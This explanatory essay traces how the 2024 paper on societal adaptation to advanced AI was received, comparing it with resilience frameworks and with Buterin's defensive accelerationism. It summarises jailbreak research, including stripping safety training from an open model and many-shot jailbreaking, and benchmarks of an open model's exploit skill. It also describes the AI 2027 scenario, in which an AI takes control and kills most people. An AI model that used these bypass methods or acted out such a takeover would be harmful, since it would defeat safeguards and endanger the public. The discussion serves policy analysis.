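# How Jamie Bernardi's Argument for Societal Adaptation to AI Was Received

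## What Bernardi and his co-authors meant by adaptation

Five researchers published the policy paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* in May 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Most proposals for managing the risks of artificial intelligence try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. The researchers think such controls are necessary but expect some dangerous capabilities to spread anyway. They argue that society should therefore also prepare to live with those capabilities, and they call this preparation adaptation.

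Jamie Bernardi, the paper's first-named author, writes in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine, that he began running a course called AI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and co-founded the education charity BlueDot Impact in August 2022. He co-wrote the paper during a 2024 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to a short biography, also titled *Jamie Bernardi*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and Hilary Greaves contributed equally and are listed in random order. The other two authors are Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung.

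### From development to impact

Bernardi and his co-authors use "adaptation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They mean reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread (their "diffusion"). Anything that changes which capabilities developers create, or who gets access to them and how, is a "capability-modifying intervention," not adaptation. If the same people have the same models in two countries, the country that can expect less harm has adapted better.

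The authors draw a causal chain with five links (development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact) to show where each kind of measure acts. In an essay for a general audience, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi explains the chain using the example of spear phishing, fraudulent email written to fool a particular person.

Suppose a company develops a model that can write and send convincing spear-phishing emails with almost no human help. The company could train the model to refuse such requests, and could keep it on its own servers and monitor what customers ask for. These capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links, development and diffusion. Now suppose they fail and scammers have a working copy.

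Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely. In the case of an email scam, a government can pass laws against it and enforce them visibly, or investigators can get better at detecting it, so that fewer people try. Defence tries to stop the emails that are still sent from causing their initial harm, the theft of someone's login details. Better spam filters help, as does public awareness of such emails. Remedy reduces the consequences after the theft. For example, an insurer or a compensation scheme can pay back some or all of the money the victim loses.

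The distinction between avoidance and control of diffusion is less clear than it appears in the diagram. If the police arrest a scammer, that is avoidance, but if the company closes the scammer's account, it changes who has access to the capability, so the measure counts as capability-modifying even though the deterrent effect is the same. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it means the definition sorts measures by the point at which they act rather than by what they achieve.

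Bernardi and his co-authors work through the examples of election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a loss of control to AI decision-makers. In the election example, they treat the initial harm as voters holding false beliefs they would not otherwise hold. Social media platforms could demand proof that a new account belongs to a human (avoidance), camera makers and editors could attach records of where an image came from (defence), and in extreme cases a government could rerun the vote (remedy), as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Remedies for attacks on critical infrastructure include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

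Much of the appeal of a hospital generator is that it has nothing to do with AI. It works whichever model the attacker used, or if there was no model at all. The drawback is that "adaptation" can cover nearly everything a competent government already does, and the framework alone gives no way to rank those measures.

Bernardi takes the idea of combining prevention with adaptation from climate policy. Countries cut emissions to limit warming, but they also build flood defences and change which crops they grow, because some warming will happen regardless. Few people see these measures as a reason to emit more. Similarly, he wants both safeguards on models and preparation for what those safeguards fail to stop.

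His other comparison is with road safety. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars had not become slower, but manufacturers had added crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving changed. The comparison is a little awkward, because an airbag is part of the car, and its nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard inside the model, which Bernardi and his co-authors do not count as adaptation. It works if the capability in question is travelling fast, which an airbag does not affect. The timescale is a bigger worry, because those improvements took decades and Bernardi concedes that AI is spreading faster and into more parts of life.

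### Why restriction alone falls short

The case for adaptation rests on three premises about capability-modifying interventions: they get harder as training gets cheaper, they can fail, and they block good uses along with bad ones. The evidence available in 2024 is now dated, so each premise is worth re-examining.

Bernardi's argument about cost relied on 2023 work by Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown. Computing power was getting cheaper, and better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less of it. The paper also cites a 2022 article by Abhinav Venigalla and Linden Li on matching the quality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, for $500,000. From such trends the authors inferred that smaller and smaller actors would be able to train advanced systems, and Bernardi's essay includes individual citizens among them. Eventually, they concluded, a regulator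 would have too many developers in too many countries to watch.

Events since then support a milder version of this claim. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So more developers, in more jurisdictions, are near the frontier. But K3.1 Pro builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, which is far more than a private citizen with a good graphics card could handle.

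The premise that safeguards fail had the most direct support in 2024. Pranav Gade and colleagues had shown in 2023 that they could cheaply strip the safety training out of a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Cem Anil and colleagues had got past the safeguards of closed models with "many-shot jailbreaking", filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Bernardi also noted that some developers chose to release models without safeguards.

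That last group still exists. The US standards agency NIST published results from British and American government testers on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, but its limited skill held it back. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

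With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a more thorough measure than refusals and tested the results with and without it. As the company scaled up the later stages of training, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

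Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%.

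The new round of training would have added about 57 percentage points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, roughly a sixth. The filter looks better if we count failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Still, anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a model that can break four in five of these targets, and Moonshot cannot recall it. One advantage of removing data over training a model to refuse is that there is no refusal to strip out. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, which may restore the missing 9.5 points.

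Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would push the absolute frontier of hacking ability forward, not to make the model harmless, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's own count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7%. The filter worked by that standard, because the released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score and the unfiltered version would have. But the released model still has an offensive capability that defenders have to deal with, which is the situation the 2024 paper was written for.

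The same release is relevant to the premise that restrictions block good uses. Bernardi argued that finding a vulnerability takes the same skill whether the finder means to exploit it or patch it, and that researchers could not tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Moonshot made a similar argument for openness, saying that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If that is right, the filter also made the model less useful to those organisations. China's draft export controls of October 2026 raise the same problem. AsiaOne reports that they would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities as well as ban exports of technology for generating malware.

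Still, this premise is the weakest of the three. After filtering, K3.1 Pro's general coding score was still within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's. Moonshot reported no coding score for the unfiltered version, so the exact loss is unknown, but it was almost certainly not severe. Some restrictions are fairly precise, and the argument for adaptation does not depend on all of them being imprecise.

### Resilience as a cycle

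In the paper, resilience means society's capacity to adapt, and adapting means following a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, find possible responses, then implement the good ones and measure whether they work. The cycle then repeats with whatever risk remains.

Assessment begins with a threat model, which describes a particular route by which an AI system might cause harm. Bernardi and his co-authors want information from every stage of that route. Reports of computing use can indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear before anyone has built them. Tests before release can show what a model can do, usage statistics show where people are using it, and incident reports show what has already gone wrong. Early information gives people more time to prepare, as when two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for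 finding vulnerabilities to spread.

Adapting to AI may require inventing new technology, as engineers invented airbags in response to car crashes. Possible responses then have to do enough good to justify their downsides, including any harm to beneficial activity.

Bernardi and his co-authors expect the most trouble with implementation. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The right institution may lack money or technical staff. Countries may also fail to coordinate. When the paper appeared, the UK AI Safety Institute had not been getting access to leading models before their release, reportedly in part because companies found it difficult to deal with several national institutes. Some harms also get harder to undo the longer they continue. The co-authors give the example of a labour market shock that grows into political instability, which is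 much harder to adapt to than the first wave of automation would have been.

That admission is awkward for a theory that relies on repeated measurement and correction. This process works when the first mistake is survivable and the next round comes soon enough.

### The recommendations, and a hard case

The paper makes nine recommendations in three groups. Those on understanding include public funding for academics and auditors who measure and predict AI risks, and systems for reporting incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. On implementation, the paper suggests that governments may need to criminalise certain harmful uses, and that teachers and journalists should keep the public up to date on what AI can do. On strategy, it recommends that governments and philanthropists fund adaptation, perhaps through new institutions that look for weak points in society as security testers do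 in a network. It also recommends that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders access to their systems, and cites Vitalik Buterin for this proposal.

Staged release looks out of place in the implementation group of the paper's recommendations for adapting. Bernardi and his co-authors ask companies to give a new system to a small group first and widen access step by step. That changes who has the capability and when, so under the paper's own scheme it is an intervention on diffusion, not adaptation.

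Bernardi and his co-authors include staged release because it gives society more time to put adaptations in place. It also lets developers watch how people use a system while it still has few users, which informs the assessment step of the cycle. Including it is consistent with their definition of adaptation if the list is read as nine things that help society adapt, rather than as nine adaptations. At any given level of diffusion, staged release does not by itself reduce the harm. If a company delays general access by six months and nobody patches a system or trains a fraud investigator in that time, the same harm occurs six months later.

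The hard case also shows how much the two approaches depend on each other, since delay is worth little unless people use it to prepare, and they often need that time. Bernardi and his co-authors were evidently worried that readers would miss this. In a statement on the paper's possible adverse impacts, they say their primary concern is that someone might read the paper as "a call to de-emphasise capability-modifying interventions", which they consider crucially important for as long as companies keep developing and deploying frontier systems. They add that adaptation is not failsafe, and that success at it would not entitle developers to make risky deployment decisions.

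### Forerunners

Bernardi and his co-authors credit the idea to earlier writers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked anyone analysing misuse to explain how society already defends itself and what new defences it could add. Their concept is nearly identical, but they apply it only to misuse by bad actors, while Bernardi and his co-authors extend it to accidents, side effects of widespread use and loss of control. Sébastien Krier's proposal in *Models on the Frontline* (2024) is narrower still. He wanted to use the most advanced models to strengthen society's defences, for example by improving cybersecurity and closing legal loopholes.

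*The case for AI adaptation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the phrase "AI adaptation" differently. It also takes the term from climate policy, but it starts from the more optimistic assumption that transformative AI is technically safe and the people who deploy it mean well. It argues that even then there will be a gap between the arrival of such systems and any fair distribution of their benefits, and that economic disruption during that gap could bring suffering to hundreds of millions of people, especially outside the United States and Western Europe. It says little about misuse. Bernardi and his co-authors do not mention the post in their 2024 paper's discussion of related work, although their framework could cover the harm it describes.

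A reader commenting under the post argues that societies can cope if AI takes fifty years to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, but that probably no safety net could keep up if it takes three. The commenter suggests expanding the adaptation agenda to include a search for the right pace of deployment and for ways to make AI companies keep to it.

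## Who used the argument, and how

Interest in making society resilient to AI has grown quickly since 2024, but only some of that growth can be traced to Bernardi and his co-authors. Some writers cite *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and build on it, while others reached similar conclusions from disaster planning or the study of industrial accidents and do not mention it.

### Measuring a country's resilience

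Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) made the fullest use of Bernardi's paper in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They complain that AI companies test their models at length but know little about the places where people will use them. The same model might do much more damage in a country that is slow to patch its software than in one that patches promptly. Their framework (SCAF) is a set of indicators meant to capture that difference.

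They take from Bernardi and his co-authors the premise that controls on models will work less well over time. They also cite the paper's causal chain as an example of the reasoning that should guide the choice of indicators, since deciding what to measure requires some theory of how the harm comes about. They borrow individual measures too, such as using AI to improve cyber defence.

Bernardi and his co-authors start with one threat, such as spear phishing, and ask where along the causal chain someone could intervene, while Gandhi and colleagues start with a country and ask how well prepared it is. They sort their indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can call on immediately after a shock, such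 as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over the medium to long term, including some of the 2024 paper's interventions. In principle, this fills a gap in the original scheme, because a government cannot work out from a causal chain which defences it lacks.

Gandhi and colleagues tried SCAF on Australia, using public data on its exposure to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks. They concluded that the country could probably improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of orders for dangerous materials, the government's own cybersecurity and its cyber workforce. They did not attempt an overall score. Their main difficulty was that they had no baseline. They had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough.

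This matters because the figures they collected could support opposite conclusions about whether a minister should worry. The Global Health Security Index ranks Australia's healthcare capacity fifth in the world, but the country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. The International Telecommunication Union puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024.

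Some of the proxies are also weak. Gandhi and colleagues use Australia's 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for cybersecurity professionals, though most of them presumably do not work in security. They also report that "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model, graded one national health plan B- against a NATO standard. They call SCAF a preliminary input to risk assessment, which seems right, since after the Australian trial it was closer to a checklist than a measurement.

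They also suggest that AI companies could use the results to set safeguards by country, for instance by making a model refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low. This would tie adaptation to capability modification more closely than Bernardi and his co-authors did. But attackers and victims often live in different countries, so looser safeguards in a well-defended country could hurt people in a poorly defended one. The suggestion also comes close to treating successful adaptation as a reason to deploy riskier systems, a reading that the 2024 paper warned against.

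SCAF does not yet cover loss of control, one of the three examples in the 2024 paper. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but thought researchers had not defined it well enough for anyone to assess how well a society could deal with it.

### From countries to companies

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, reversed SCAF's focus to examine how a company's decisions affect the resilience of the society around it. They applied it to the risk from AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out real-world tasks. They cite Bernardi and his co-authors for the general shift from preventing AI harms at the source to improving society's response, but their method comes from SCAF.

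They drew up 16 indicators, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 related keywords, and kept 142 excerpts that matched. Microsoft did best where resilience overlaps with its product strategy, as with security products and systems for verifying an agent's identity. It did worse on fixed red lines, obligations to shut systems down, incident disclosure, and remedies for people harmed.

Two of the areas where Simons and colleagues found commitments lacking were among those with the most excerpts. Risk thresholds produced 25, more than any other indicator, and error remediation produced 15, the fourth-highest total. A company can write a lot about a subject without promising anything, and the researchers noticed this only because they read the excerpts as well as counting them. Their evidence concerns what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does.

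Simons and colleagues did not use the 2024 paper's definition of adaptation. They treat the reach of a company's products as a source of vulnerability, and they include limits on what agents may do among their indicators. Under the earlier definitions, changing either would be a capability-modifying intervention. The wider scope makes sense for a company, which controls its own products, but it means a high score on the indicators would not show that society had adapted in Bernardi's sense.

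Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies already use the term to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Talk of resilience can make a technology's arrival sound inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. Bernardi and his co-authors have a partial defence, because they also want restrictions on capabilities. But a company could quote only their case for adaptation and use it to argue against those restrictions.

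Other citations are less informative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) both cite the paper, which is evidence that it reached writers with quite different concerns, but not that it changed their minds. SCAF has gained some recognition of its own and is cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

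The most prominent recent treatment of resilience is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, an organisation can resist a cyberattack with multi-factor authentication, absorb it by isolating infected systems and running essential services on backup systems, and recover by restoring data from offline copies. Incident reporting and incentives for better security are forms of adaptation because they reduce vulnerability to the next attack.

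"Adapt" is therefore much narrower here than in the 2024 paper, where all of these measures would count as adaptation. SCAF's categories differ from both. The table omits its vulnerability category, which describes a society's condition rather than a response to it.

| Source | Before the harm | During and after the harm | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* | Avoidance, defence | Remedy | No separate category |
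| Gandhi and colleagues | Adaptive capacity | Coping capacity | Adaptive capacity |
| Bengio and colleagues | Resist | Absorb, recover | Adapt |

Bernardi and one of his co-authors, Markus Anderljung, are among the roughly 70 people thanked as informal reviewers. They had a chance to comment, but we can't tell from a list of names what they said or whether anyone acted on it. Bengio and colleagues cite SCAF for the points that risks depend on a model's surroundings as well as on the model, and that knowing a society's baseline helps in designing measures. This is at most an indirect link to the 2024 paper, since Gandhi and colleagues drew the first point largely from other researchers.

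Bengio and colleagues describe a repeating process of forecasting risks, piloting responses and evaluating the results. This closely resembles Bernardi's cycle, but they may not have taken it from Bernardi. The source they give for their diagram is a 2012 article on the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) from a home healthcare journal.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are against harms from AI, although research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that such measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, while others, such as software for detecting AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

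How much this matters depends on the measure. A hospital generator hardly needs a separate trial for blackouts caused by AI, but a public campaign about AI-generated video does, because people might learn to spot fakes or might stop believing genuine footage. Even a proven measure can fail because of weakness elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

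Funders had begun to commit money by February 2026, when the report came out. The largest sum is a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers, and Bengio and colleagues do not say how much of the money is for resilience. The other commitments are far smaller:

- OpenAI itself committed $50 million to initiatives including AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
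- Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact.
- The UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, totalling up to £4 million, for projects that safeguard societal systems.

Microsoft and OpenAI also announced a joint $2 million Societal Resilience Fund on 7 May 2024. The adaptation paper appeared the same month, so companies were using the phrase "societal resilience" before the paper could have had much effect.

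Bengio and colleagues call known investment in resilience small compared with overall investment in AI. They compare it with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024 and the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project is meant to spend over four years. If the foundation spends its whole $25 billion pledge on resilience, that will still be only 5% of the Stargate figure. But it will be nearly three-quarters of the generative AI figure, so that comparison would no longer hold, although the foundation may spread its spending over many years. How much of the pledge will go to resilience is the biggest unknown in the funding figures. Everything else listed here comes to less than $100 million.

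Bengio and colleagues attribute underinvestment partly to incentives. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it, and AI developers bear only part of the harm their systems cause.

### A separate route to resilience

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argues that firms and countries still have a reason to pay for resilience, because it can be a competitive advantage. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. He bases this on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, however good the safety devices are. Jackson thinks adding AI agents to such systems will make the problem worse.

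If he is right, what counts is how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after its losses from accidents. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint, and the long period of using it to a marathon. A country that loses the sprint could still benefit more than the winner if it handles accidents better. Some evidence suggests that many firms are unprepared. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

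This conclusion fits the argument made by Bernardi and his co-authors, but Jackson does not cite them. His sources include work on supply chains and on homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as well as a 2023 guide to AI resilience for UK policymakers that predates the adaptation paper. Similar ideas were evidently available from several places.

Jackson's case has its own weakness. His four hypothetical futures all assume large benefits from AI and differ only in the type and scale of the risks, so resilience is bound to look important. They show that resilience could decide who gains most from AI, but not that accidents will do enough damage for that to happen.

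Competition may also encourage the wrong kind of resilience, because a firm has more reason to protect its own operations than to protect strangers. The Microsoft study fits this pattern, although it covers only one company. Simons and colleagues give the example of a recession-proof tobacco company, which manages its own risks very well while selling a harmful product.

### Bernardi's own advocacy

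Bernardi has continued to work on the subject. He planned to spend his fellowship at IAPS looking for practical ways governments could help society adapt, and studying what the UK and US could learn from each other's AI policies. He has also written about AI companions, chatbots designed to simulate personal relationships.

In a 2024 paper, Bernardi, Merlin Stein and Dunlop called on governments to increase and connect their monitoring of AI systems after release. Gandhi and colleagues cite it when they list the evidence that SCAF still needs. The monitoring paper may prove as useful to them as the adaptation paper, because a government cannot choose sensible indicators without knowing how people use AI and what has already gone wrong.

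BlueDot Impact includes both *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* in a podcast of narrated readings from its courses. The podcast introduces the argument to people new to the field, but Bernardi helped found the charity, so this is weak evidence that the argument has spread on its own merits. The only other known recording is a 2023 podcast on careers in AI safety, which predates the paper.

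Bernardi ended *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* by promising posts on real-world initiatives, on who is responsible for which parts of resilience, and on defensive accelerationism, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that protect people. Simons and colleagues have begun to address the question of responsibility, at least for companies that deploy agents. Defensive accelerationism is a more delicate topic for Bernardi because it overlaps with much of what he and his co-authors call defence.

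## How adaptation differs from defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), about six months before *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* appeared. Bernardi and his co-authors cite the essay in their recommendation to "Use Defensive AI", which makes defensive technology one part of adaptation. Buterin's view concerns technology and political power in general, and he thinks it would be valid even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded.

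### What the "d" stands for

Buterin was responding to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress in nearly every area. He shares much of its enthusiasm and thinks delaying useful technology by even a decade is extremely harmful. But he also thinks the direction of progress matters, and doubts that the profit motive will lead to the right one.

The "d" in d/acc can mean defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The last comes from "differential technology development", an older idea among effective altruists, who wanted to promote technologies that favour defence and discourage those that favour attack. In his January 2025 review, *d/acc*, Buterin combined all four meanings as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

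Vitalik Buterin names four fields of defence. Macro defence covers large physical things, and he thinks resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine online during the war, is more underrated than missile shields. Biological defence includes air filtering, monitoring wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines that local facilities can make from open-source instructions. Cyber defence deals with cases where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet, while info defence deals with cases where they may disagree, such as misleading political claims. He likes Community Notes as a response to such claims. This feature of Twitter (now X) displays corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve them. He admits that some of this fits the label "defence" only loosely.

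Vitalik Buterin argues against central control partly from geography. Switzerland, he says, has kept an unusually decentralised government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe produced no such government. People who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector who might later turn on them. Similarly, a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. The geographical evidence is suggestive at best, since many mountainous countries are governed very differently from Switzerland.

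In the 2025 review, Buterin adds the more direct argument that the centre is often the source of the danger. His examples include the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He also ran nine small social media polls asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. A majority chose delay every time, although people who answer Buterin's polls are not a random sample.

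### Four differences

Buterin mainly wants people to build technologies, along with some social tools such as prediction markets. Bernardi and his co-authors treat technologies as only one tool alongside laws, public education and compensation.

They also differ on who should act. Bernardi and his co-authors address most of their recommendations to governments and AI companies. Buterin looks more to open-source developers, and to cryptocurrency communities as early users. This creates a funding problem, because a free vaccine design or security tool may have no business model. His latest answer is "deep funding", in which jurors compare two projects at a time by how much each contributed to a third. Competing AI models then extend those judgements to thousands of other comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight. Bengio and colleagues instead list government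 remedies for underinvestment in resilience, such as tax credits, public procurement and promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it.

Decentralisation is a goal in itself for Buterin. Bernardi and his co-authors mention the spread of decision-making power as one benefit of open AI development, which adaptation could make safer. Under their definition, a highly centralised state that patched its software quickly would count as well adapted, but Buterin would still worry about it.

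Finally, d/acc deals much less with what happens after harm. Resilient infrastructure limits the damage from an attack, so it overlaps with remedy, but Buterin has no general programme for compensating victims or repairing institutions.

Adaptation takes AI capabilities and their diffusion as given, while Buterin has views on both. He wants developers to build AI tools that work closely with people rather than highly autonomous agents. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which AI takes over the world, he argues that capabilities need to spread to maintain a balance of power. Bernardi and his co-authors would class building such tools as capability modification and spreading capabilities as a matter of diffusion. So d/acc does not fit inside adaptation, although they cite it as if it did.

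### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal group uses a widely available AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shut down its network. Buterin does not discuss such a case, so his view in the right-hand column below is an inference from his general position.

| Measure | Adaptation | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds and patches flaws first | Yes, as defence | Yes, preferably open-source |
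| Login keys and software that isolates intruders | Yes, as defence | Yes |
| Backup power | Yes, as remedy | Yes, as resilient infrastructure |
| Compensation for patients | Yes, as remedy | No general scheme |
| International agreements to prosecute attackers | Yes, as avoidance | Acceptable, but second best |
| State monitoring for intruders | Yes, as avoidance | Suspect |

The disagreement about prosecution is one of emphasis. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could armour everyone well enough to make killing impossible. Buterin had partly conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that he did not want a world where everyone has to wear body armour. For the hospital, stronger defences look like the better option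 if the attackers live in a country that will not extradite them.

Whether governments should monitor critical systems is harder to settle. Bernardi and his co-authors suggest that governments get better at detecting intruders in these systems, including those who stay hidden for long periods. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and use them to attack. A monitoring service with access to every hospital in the country would be an attractive target. But a small hospital has nobody watching its network overnight, and a national service can spot the same intruder in several places. The monitoring is probably worth having against an ordinary criminal gang, though Buterin's objection gets stronger as the attacker gets more capable.

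### Can defenders keep up?

d/acc relies above all on people being able to shift the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, towards defence. Researchers have measured this balance by cost, damage or difficulty. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sensibly suggests that which side is ahead matters less than which way AI pushes the balance. This helps Buterin, whose argument does not require defenders to be ahead already.

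He does need to know which technologies will help them. Bengio and colleagues caution that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but an attacker could use a similar tool to find flaws to exploit. In biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND study by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

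Buterin acknowledged in 2023 that some technologies fall on both sides of the line between offence and defence, but argued that such edge cases do not refute the principle. That argument is fair for nuclear power, one of his examples, but less convincing for tools that find software flaws, because they are central to cyber defence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue more broadly that AI often favours attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen can copy itself during the long time it takes to develop a cure. Defenders of a power grid have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore spread dual-use technology widely only where it favours defence.

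Buterin could accept that rule, since he also wants to be selective, but he favours different biological defences. Clean air works against unidentified pathogens, so it can help before there is a cure. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, early warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would give an eighteenfold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. The figures also depend on most buildings having the equipment.

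That last assumption points to another serious criticism of d/acc, that inventing a defence does not get anyone to use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this to organisations that lag behind in cybersecurity. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had earlier found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. But defenders benefit only if they spend the money. A free bug-finder does little for a hospital that never installs the patches. Buterin's best answer, added in 2025, is to make the owners of insecure equipment liable.

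Adaptation sometimes relies on the same premise. Bernardi and his co-authors hope that companies at the frontier can find and fix flaws before others exploit them using weaker, widely available models. But one of those co-authors, Lennart Heim, had already noted with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that some capabilities may inherently favour attack. For example, even a very capable protein-structure prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

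The rest of adaptation depends less on defenders having the advantage. The hospital's generator is useful when an attack has succeeded. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request, a measure that Bengio and colleagues list. Screening counts as avoidance because it makes an attack harder to begin, whoever would have the advantage after a release. It also fits awkwardly with decentralisation, because it works poorly if customers can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, and some authority has to prevent that.

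Still, avoidance and remedy do not work in every case. Buterin points out that an engineered virus may be impossible to trace to its maker, which weakens any threat of punishment. Remedies also depend on institutions that a bad enough pandemic could overwhelm. Adaptation can work better than d/acc in a world that favours attackers, but mainly against attacks that leave most of society functioning.

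### The dispute over AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world economy. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and kills almost everyone.

Buterin objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. Software developers whose bug-finding agents are as good as attackers' could remove flaws before release. People could use AI loyal to them to resist manipulation by a more persuasive AI.

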